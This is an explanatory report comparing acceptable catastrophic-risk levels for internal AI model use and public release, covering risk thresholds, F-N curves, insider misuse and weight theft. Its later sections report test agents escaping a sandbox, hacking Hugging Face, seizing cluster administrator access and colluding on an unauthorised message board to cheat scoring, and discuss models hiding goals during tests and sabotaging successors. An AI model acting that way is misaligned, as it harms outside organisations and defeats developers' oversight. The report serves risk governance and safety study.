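# Acceptable Risk Levels for Internal AI Model Use Compared with Public Release

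## Internal use and public release of AI models

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually use a new model internally before they release it. Employees and automated agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, use the model to write software, run experiments and analyse data. Weeks or months later, the company may release it to the public or keep it internal. Both internal use and public release carry some risk of very large harm. For instance, a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or it could act against its developer's wishes while it has access to important systems. Developers and governments have to decide how much of this risk to accept in each setting.

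This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so theft is a risk as soon as the weights exist.

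*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal use has the same meaning in this section. It includes use by the company's own AI agents, which the Apollo report says could be among the users or even the only users. Public release means making a model available to the general public through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights. Limited release means giving access only to selected outside partners. SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly than the Apollo report, as making a model available to a third party other than one that mainly develops or evaluates it. A model that only its developer uses is therefore not deployed in that sense, although other parts of the law cover internal use.

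### The life of a model

During training, few people interact with the model. Much of the work happens in reinforcement learning environments, artificial tasks where the model tries actions and the training process rewards the successful ones. The model can access whatever the researchers have built into the environment, and it may not yet have learned to refuse dangerous requests. Monitoring can also fall behind training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built an automated classifier to flag bad behaviour in them. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August 2026, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

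Testing brings in more people, some of them at outside firms and government institutes. Testers often switch safeguards off because they learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try. This makes the security of the test environment very important. Two disclosures in 2026 showed that models can get into outsiders' systems even when very few people have access to the models. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models under test had got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic later explained that they had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment at an outside company. Nine days before that disclosure, OpenAI had reported that several of its own models had broken out of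 an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal use from development on the ground that the model is already operating and producing value, though only for the organisation that made it. The boundary is unclear in practice because a company keeps testing and modifying a model that its engineers already rely on. Access may extend to the whole company, including contractors, or be limited to certain teams or a few leaders. Stix and colleagues classify internal uses by how much people delegate to the model, from answering an employee's questions, to taking over part of a project, to working as a virtual employee that makes decisions alone.

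Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public could use it, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. This early access can give the developer a large advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as calling the Astra model probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not get it. Sottiaux added that some plans had moved forward by six months. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

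Some models are used only internally. Anthropic's researchers rely heavily on a system known only as Model 2 to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Other models may also stay internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI, and among other AI researchers, over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

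Models used internally may lack the safeguards applied to public releases, and not always intentionally. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but that the filters did not run on its contractors' exchanges with the models until April 2026. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its agents' work and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

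In a limited release, the developer chooses who can use the model, such as a few customers, a government agency, or specialists who try to provoke harmful behaviour before others can. Developers learn from these users and adjust the safeguards before releasing the model more widely. At this stage, the model works more with partners' data and systems than with the developer's own. Vetted partners may also face fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main document on catastrophic risk, provides for exempting trusted users from some blocking filters.

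Public release gives access to people the developer knows little or nothing about. They normally use the model through an interface that meters and logs their requests, and the safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, filters, and terms of use. The model can reach whatever a customer connects it to, but the product gives it no route into the developer's code or training systems. The safeguards may be unreliable, because some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals. If the weights can be downloaded, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

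### Three differences between the settings

Kwon and Casper group the contrasts between internal and external use under configuration, access and application.

A model's configuration includes which requests it will comply with and what it has permission to access. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. They may also let the model read proprietary code, write experimental code and start training runs. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to make training faster. The agent could then edit the code that will train the company's next model, run a trial and keep the version that worked. A public chatbot with the same weights could suggest such an edit to a customer but could not make it on the developer's servers. Human engineers have usually reviewed this kind of code before it takes effect, and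 Stix and colleagues worry that agents will come to write it faster than people can check it.

Customers type requests, but an employee with privileged access may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every request) or change the model's behavioural guidelines and its connections to other tools. Such an employee could tell a widely used internal assistant to favour the employee's own interests, and colleagues might not notice. A carelessly written prompt could also cause harm. Sometimes the users are themselves AI systems, with one deciding which others to call on, and Kwon and Casper expect such combinations to behave in ways that no single system would alone.

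Third, the model does different work inside the company. Public products mostly serve outside customers, but internally the same model might study detailed records of user behaviour, help to set business strategy or do AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A mistake in the design of a successor can affect every product built on it, not just one customer's spreadsheet. Kwon and Casper therefore treat internal use as upstream of public release, because decisions made inside the company shape the models that everyone else later gets.

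It is hard for outsiders to judge how far this picture fits any particular company. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described their account of internal safeguards as speculative and found no public evidence about which resources internal models could reach. Kwon and Casper relied largely on executives' public statements. Later disclosures support parts of the picture and complicate others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring, code review, and sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. An internal model can therefore have weaker refusals than its public counterpart and still operate under controls that a developer could hardly impose on a customer's computer. Saying that internal use has "fewer safeguards" is too simple, because the safeguards are partly of a different kind.

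### Safety frameworks, safety cases and the meaning of catastrophe

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It typically pairs capability levels with safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's policy did this, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

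A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's report roughly follows this form in its section on misaligned models, which are models whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The section rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Because the conclusion depends on these claims, a critic can challenge it by disputing a single claim.

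Both kinds of document are about avoiding catastrophe, a word with no agreed meaning. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition applies to developing, storing and using a model as well as to deploying it.

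In its policy, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, the most severe that advanced AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. One of its thresholds, for new biological and chemical weapons, concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. But Anthropic has also used the smaller measure in a confidential draft of its proposals to the US Congress, which would block models that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

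California's definition of a catastrophe has a much lower threshold than Anthropic's. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in property damage and hurt nobody could be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall far short of one under Anthropic's. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is therefore a much greater risk under Anthropic's definition. The definitions also differ in a way that matters for internal use. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage by a model that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if nothing visible happens at the time. California's test is based on deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, and slow sabotage of a successor's training does not fit easily within it.

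### The question

Suppose a developer can estimate the probability that a model will cause an incident that kills a thousand people over the next year, both from internal use and from public release. The two estimates will probably differ, since employees are few and vetted but the model they use can reach far more of the company's systems. A separate question is whether the probability that society accepts for such an incident should also differ between the two settings. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which concerns the size of the risk. Someone could agree and still hold that society should tolerate a higher probability of those deaths from internal use, perhaps because of what the research might achieve, or a lower one, perhaps because outsiders cannot see the danger or object to it.

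## What a risk tolerance has to specify

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept, for a stated period or decision. It can be written as a numerical limit, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills a thousand people". If a company leaves out the number of deaths or the period, it can appear to hold internal use and public release to the same standard while accepting far more risk from one of them.

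Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the term risk tolerance, by which they mean the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set this tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should set and document their own until then.

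### Tolerances, thresholds, safeguards and estimates

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that includes most of the terms people tend to confuse. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The tolerance is the 1% yearly chance of that much damage. The 60% score is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a requirement, and the security is a safeguard. The developer also needs a risk estimate, its best judgment of how likely the damage is with this model and security. The estimate might be 0.3% or 4%, and it could be wrong. The tolerance is a choice about what risk to accept, so new evidence about the model does not make it true or false.

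In this scheme, any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they mostly have to limit capabilities.

Companies usually make decisions with capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend that they keep doing so for now, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and that they use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds. But a capability threshold is of little use for comparing internal use with public release. Releasing a model doesn't change its abilities, even if the number of people who could misuse it grows from a few thousand to many millions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that capability thresholds mainly capture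 whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. A developer that applies the same capability threshold in both settings may be accepting a different level of risk in each without having chosen either level.

Comparing safeguards can mislead too. A tolerance applies to what risk managers call residual risk, the level that remains after safeguards, rather than inherent risk, the level before them. If employees use a model without filters and the public uses it with them, the developer may have the same tolerance for both, because the filters may offset a much higher inherent risk from public use.

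### Severity and the F-N curve

A risk tolerance has to specify both how severe a harm is and how likely it may be before the company has to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set the severity for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Those figures do not specify how likely such an attack may be before xAI has to act. None of the companies in the evaluation expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

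Campos and colleagues would eventually like tolerances to be expressed as probability multiplied by severity. A 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, for example, gives 10 expected deaths a year. This method is hard to apply to the largest harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. Any probability above zero, however small, would then put the expected harm above any finite limit, and nobody could ever run the model. For harms that are hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

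Multiplying also hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. Engineers show this difference with an F-N curve, which plots the yearly probability (F) of an accident that kills at least N people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, builds one from two possible accidents that cannot both happen. One has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing 10 people, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100. The chance of at least 10 deaths is 1.1%, since either accident would cause that many. The curve drops to 0.1% when N is between 11 and 100, and to zero above 100.

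Each accident contributes 0.1 expected deaths per year, so a limit on expected deaths would treat them alike. A regulator can instead draw a limit line on the graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. Suppose the line allows a 2% chance of 10 or more deaths. If the tolerated probability falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the line allows 0.2% at 100 deaths and the system passes. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a steeper slope, on which the tolerated probability falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. The line would then allow only 0.02% at 100 deaths, and the same system would fail. The choice of slope could matter a great deal if public release caused more small incidents and internal use caused fewer but larger ones.

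### Units and scope

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each time it approves a model for internal use or public release. In one year it approves 12 models or major upgrades for internal use and makes 3 public releases. If every decision carries the maximum accepted risk, internal use has about a 0.12% chance of causing a catastrophe that year, four times the 0.03% from public release, even though the limit per decision is the same. To hold internal use to 0.03% a year as well, the developer would need a limit of 1 in 40,000 per internal approval.

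This calculation treats the risks as independent. If the 12 approvals covered successive versions of one model with the same hidden flaw, the versions would tend to be safe or dangerous together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be below 0.12%. A per-decision limit also gives developers an incentive to group upgrades, because a single approval for a year's worth of them would use one allowance instead of 12.

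A risk limit set per model allows the same total risk whether the model runs for a month or for five years. A yearly limit avoids this, but it still has to specify when a harm must occur to count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the limit. One solution would be to count the months of use separately from the period in which harm might follow. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, which both measure how long the hazard is present.

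The developer also has to decide which pathways each limit covers. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million later replaced them, which left the total about the same. If an AI developer set limits of 1 in 10,000 each for theft, misuse and sabotage by the model, it would accept a risk of about 3 in 10,000 overall. Campos and colleagues describe the overall tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among different capabilities, which makes the total explicit.

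Even a total for one company is incomplete because, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out, society accepts risk from all the companies collectively. The developer in the example above runs a total risk of about 0.15% a year, so five such developers would together run about 0.75%.

### Who bears the harm

Many regulators set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. According to Koessler and colleagues, a common individual limit is a 1 in a million chance of death per year. That is a small risk for someone who lives beside a factory, but if an AI model exposed all 8 billion people to it, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. An individual limit is therefore too loose for a hazard that could reach everyone.

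Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on AI risk may need to cover harm anywhere in the world. This applies to internal use as well, because a stolen or sabotaged model could harm people outside the company even if only employees can use it. A tolerance can also protect some groups more than others. For example, the rules for American oil and gas facilities set stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

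### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model creates. Marginal risk is the difference it makes compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, and it makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Some cyberattacks would have happened anyway, so a developer is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk in such cases, but want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

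A moving baseline can hide accumulated risk. If ten successive models each add 0.01 percentage points of yearly risk compared with the one before, each may look acceptable, but the last leaves the world with 0.1 points more risk than before the first. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the total increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline includes the AI models already available.

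For internal use, competitors' public models are often a poor baseline because the internal model may be more capable than any of them. Whether a limit applies to absolute or marginal risk can decide whether a release goes ahead. If the possible theft of a model's weights creates a 0.02% yearly chance of catastrophe, and releasing the model would add 0.03 percentage points, the developer could release it under a marginal limit of 0.04% but not under an absolute limit of 0.04%, because the total risk would be 0.05%.

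### Best estimates and upper bounds

A risk tolerance must state which estimate of the probability of catastrophe has to meet the limit, such as the most likely value, the average or an upper bound. Otherwise, two people can agree on a limit of 1 in 10,000 and on all the evidence, and still disagree about whether a model meets it. Suppose the evidence leaves a 90% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 500, because testers may have missed something. The most likely value is well within the limit. The average, weighted by how plausible each value is, is about 1 in 4,800, more than twice the limit. An upper bound that the true value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding would be 1 in 500, twenty times the limit.

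Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers that grow with the possible measurement error and the level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, which has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. They found that developers' own thresholds often lack such margins. If a developer used its best estimate of risk for internal use and an upper bound for public release, it would in effect apply a stricter limit to public release, even if both policies stated the same number.

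### What can justify a different tolerance

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial hazards, defined tolerating a risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) as being willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, and in the confidence that it "is being properly controlled". Tolerability therefore depends on more than the size of the risk. HSE adds that people do not bear major industrial risks voluntarily, and that the risks and benefits may fall on different people. A dam, for example, endangers those who live near it, while people further away share the benefits.

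One way to test a claim that internal use deserves a higher or lower risk tolerance than public release is to assume that the estimated probability and severity of catastrophe, after safeguards, are the same in both settings. If the claim then gives no reason to accept the risk in one setting and refuse it in the other, it was only about the size of the risk. It may justify lighter or heavier safeguards, but not a different tolerance.

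Five kinds of difference between the settings can pass the test. One setting might bring greater benefits, have the consent of more of the people at risk, distribute harms and benefits more fairly, or have effects that are easier to reverse. There might also be better grounds for trusting its risk estimate, but if the limit already applies to a cautious upper bound, lowering the limit for a less trustworthy estimate would count the same doubt twice. A difference that passes the test is relevant, but someone would still have to show that it is large enough to change the limit.

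Internal models have few users, which lowers the estimated risk of misuse. Suppose the limit for misuse is 1 in 10,000 per year in both settings, and the estimated risk without filters is 1 in 1,000 from public release and 1 in 50,000 from a few thousand vetted employees. The developer must reduce the public risk tenfold but needs no filters internally, so the same limit allows lighter safeguards for internal use. If the developer then asked for an internal limit of 1 in 1,000 because it had few users, it would be counting that fact twice, since the risk estimate already includes it.

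A developer can shut down an internal model quickly, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The risk estimate should include part of this advantage, because a quick shutdown would stop some incidents before they became catastrophes. Even when the estimates for internal use and release are equal, though, the difference is a reason to set a lower tolerance for releasing weights. If the developer learns a month later that its estimate was ten times too low, it can end internal use and avoid much of the remaining risk, but the downloaded copies will stay in circulation. This reason is much weaker when the public can only use the model through an interface, because the developer can close that too. Switching off an internal model also would not retrieve stolen weights or repair a successor that the model had already sabotaged.

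One could object that drawing the line here leaves out the cost of safeguards, which Koessler and colleagues count as a possible reason for a higher tolerance. Other industries often use two limits, so that cost affects how far below the upper limit an operator must reduce risk, but not the upper limit itself. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the gain.

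However, costs and benefits are hard to separate. If a security review delays medical research by a month, the delay is both a cost of the review and a loss of the research's benefits. It would be odd to let those benefits raise the tolerance but ignore them when they appear as a cost. A partial answer is to count only losses to society, not the developer's own expenses or any loss of its lead over competitors. On that view, the delay to medical research can still support a higher tolerance, and the line between safeguards and tolerances is less sharp than the test implies.

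## How each kind of use could lead to catastrophe

The main pathways from a model to a catastrophe are misuse by outsiders, misuse by insiders, theft of the weights, and harmful action by a misaligned model. A developer has to estimate the risk from each separately, because a fact that lowers one risk may not lower another. For example, having few users makes misuse less likely, but it does not restrain a misaligned model that can edit the company's training code.

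### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) assesses the risks of internal use in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would assess a suspect. It considers two possible sources of harm, a model acting on its own initiative and an employee or contractor with privileged access. Means is the ability to cause the harm, including the ability to hide it. Motive is an inclination to cause it. Opportunity depends on whether the company's access controls, permissions and monitoring leave a chance to act undetected.

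Deliberate harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer could in principle defend internal use by showing that one of them is missing. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving evidence on all three anyway, in case new findings undermine one of the arguments. To study a model's motive, testers can stage a honeypot, in which the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer. To study its opportunity, they can tell it to defeat the company's safeguards and count how often it succeeds. To assess the risk from employees, a company can compare how much its internal and public models would help someone make a weapon, review background checks and past security violations, and count the people with each level of access.

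Arguments that a model lacks the means are the most likely to weaken, because models keep improving. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because their capabilities were limited. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important, since a very capable model that a company uses everywhere will have the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes behave well during tests while pursuing different goals.

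Delaney and colleagues designed the scheme for internal use, but it also helps explain how public release differs. Among many millions of users, a few will probably want to cause mass harm, and the developer relies on safeguards to deny them the means and opportunity. Employees have much better opportunities to cause such harm, so the developer depends more on their lack of motive.

### Misuse by outsiders and insiders

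Suppose one person in 10 million would try to use a model to kill many people in a given year. A public model with 100 million users would have about ten such users. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting past the safeguards and carrying out the attack, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be about 0.0005.

At the same rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of employing such a person. But a malicious employee might have a version of the model that never refuses, plenty of computing power and a good understanding of the company's monitoring. If the employee's chance of success were 1 in 5, the yearly probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. In this invented example, a malicious insider is 4,000 times as likely to succeed as a malicious outsider. The total risk from insiders is still only one-fifth of the risk from outsiders, because the public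 model has 20,000 times as many users.

The weakest assumption is that employees are as likely to be malicious as everyone else. Vetting should make them less so, but a foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee, or get its own agent hired, for the access that comes with the job. If a hostile government already has an agent inside the company, the rate of malice in the general population is irrelevant. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk of such agents. They also cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more security than it had achieved.

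A developer can watch for suspicious requests from the public, but it usually can't see what a user does in a laboratory afterwards. Misuse by insiders should be easier to detect, because the developer knows who they are and can log everything they do with the model. However, insiders may know what the monitoring looks for, and some may be able to change it, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to describe their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence. They also suggest requiring more than one person to authorise sensitive operations, which would force a malicious employee to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

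A company can ban a customer or cut off an employee within minutes, but that doesn't undo help the model has already given, such as instructions for making a weapon. Public misuse can spread further than internal misuse before the company reacts, because a user who finds a way around the safeguards can post it online for thousands of others.

If the allegations are true, the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 shows that vetting can fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room the engineer had no authority to enter. OpenAI staff found the device about two days later. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described the recording as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations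 about the company's technology. The engineer, who had worked at OpenAI for more than a year, is presumed innocent until proven guilty.

The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not with misusing a model or stealing weights. Even if the engineer is guilty, someone who would spy on executives might never help with a mass killing. One arrest also can't establish how common malicious insiders are, since companies may not detect other cases or may not disclose them.

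### Theft of weights and possession risk

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model. Companies usually test cars, toys and medicines before selling them, because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. METR instead compares powerful AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone uses them.

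If a developer withdraws a model from the public and also ends internal use, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the developer's service, and the developer's employees and agents can no longer cause new harm with it. But METR points out that someone could still steal the weights, even if the company never runs the model again. This possession risk starts once training has produced weights worth stealing. It lasts until the company destroys every copy, or until freely available models are so good that a thief would gain little.

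Possession risk therefore exists whether a model is used internally or released publicly. If a developer attributed all of it to internal use, keeping a model internal would look more dangerous than it is, and releasing the model would look safer by comparison. It is better to list possession risk separately, count it once, and attribute to each kind of use only the extra theft risk it creates. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe through theft is 0.0002 when the weights are in locked storage, 0.00025 when employees also use the model, and 0.0003 when the public does too. Internal use then adds 0.00005 and public release adds another 0.00005. The original 0.0002 is possession risk, which exists either way.

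It is unclear whether internal use or public release adds more to the risk of theft. Serving millions of customers may require copies of the weights in more data centres, and a release shows potential thieves what the model can do. METR acknowledges that secrecy about a model's existence or abilities provides some protection. But researchers and their agents may need much closer access to the weights than any customer gets. Delaney and colleagues note that a model far ahead of its public rivals is also a more attractive target. They judge, without measurements, that outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

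Theft can be hard to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Once thieves have the weights, the developer can neither monitor the model nor switch it off, whether it was in internal use or publicly released. The main defence is to make theft harder. Pausing use alone does not reduce the risk of theft, because the developer still holds the weights. While its Astra model was unreleased, OpenAI strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights and paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

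An intrusion into Anthropic's business systems shows how quickly outsiders can get into a leading developer's computers. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents had got in through third-party software. The agents, run by the cybersecurity startup Cathedral, accessed salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Washington Post. Anthropic replied that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day.

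Anthropic also said that the intrusion did not compromise its weights, source code or users' conversations. The incident does not show that Cathedral, or anyone else, could have stolen a model, because a company can protect its weights much more strongly than its sales and personnel systems. Information from meetings and messages could still help a thief choose whom to target or impersonate. The incident helps little in comparing internal use with public release, because a company that did only one of them could have the same weakness in its business software.

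### Harmful action by a misaligned model

When the model itself is the source of the danger, the number of human users matters less than how many copies are running, what they can access and how closely people monitor them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned model to an insider who misuses authorised access, and warns that a model might also covertly expand its access. The comparison is imperfect because copies of a model have the same weights, so a dangerous tendency in one is probably present in all of them, whereas one employee's dishonesty is weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

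A publicly released model usually runs as far more copies than an internal one, each with access to whatever its customer has connected. The smaller number of copies used internally may be able to reach the developer's code, computing clusters and perhaps the weights. An internal copy could try to smuggle the weights out of the company, or sabotage the next model by corrupting the data, code or tests that engineers use to train it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be difficult to detect. The damage might come only after the company released the sabotaged model.

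Misbehaviour is, in principle, easier to detect in internal use, because the developer can record everything a model does on the company's computers, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). The developer can see much less of what a public model does inside a customer's systems. However, a public model has many customers and outside researchers who may notice a problem that the developer has missed. With an internal model, there may be nobody outside the company to notice a problem until the model has harmed someone.

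The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the clearest public example of this pathway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. When agents got stuck on their tasks, they looked for ways to cheat, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

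METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part. Those that joined most often did so to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it. They clearly had the means and opportunity to cause serious harm, but their motive was much more ordinary than a wish to harm humanity.

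OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand its significance. The company already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but it had not extended this monitoring to these tests. Its security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI later found that its updated monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result somewhat overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident.

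OpenAI also repeated the hacking test with the software and standing instructions that it uses for ChatGPT, and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that result is typical, the same model could be far more dangerous in an internal test than in a public product, because the controls around it differ. However, the result comes from a single test that OpenAI designed after the incident. METR and Redwood did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

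Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done, and a company will struggle to reverse its agents' actions if it cannot quickly establish what they were. OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that in late September the company was still reviewing past activity and had notified dozens of outside organisations about this and other incidents.

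The incident was not a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident does not show how likely this forecast is. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the agents also did not sabotage a successor model. Because the incident arose in a test that encouraged hacking, it cannot be used to estimate the rate of serious harm in everyday internal work such as writing software.

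Companies other than OpenAI have had this problem too. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases in which agents at the major AI companies clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. However, several of these cases happened during testing rather than ordinary internal work.

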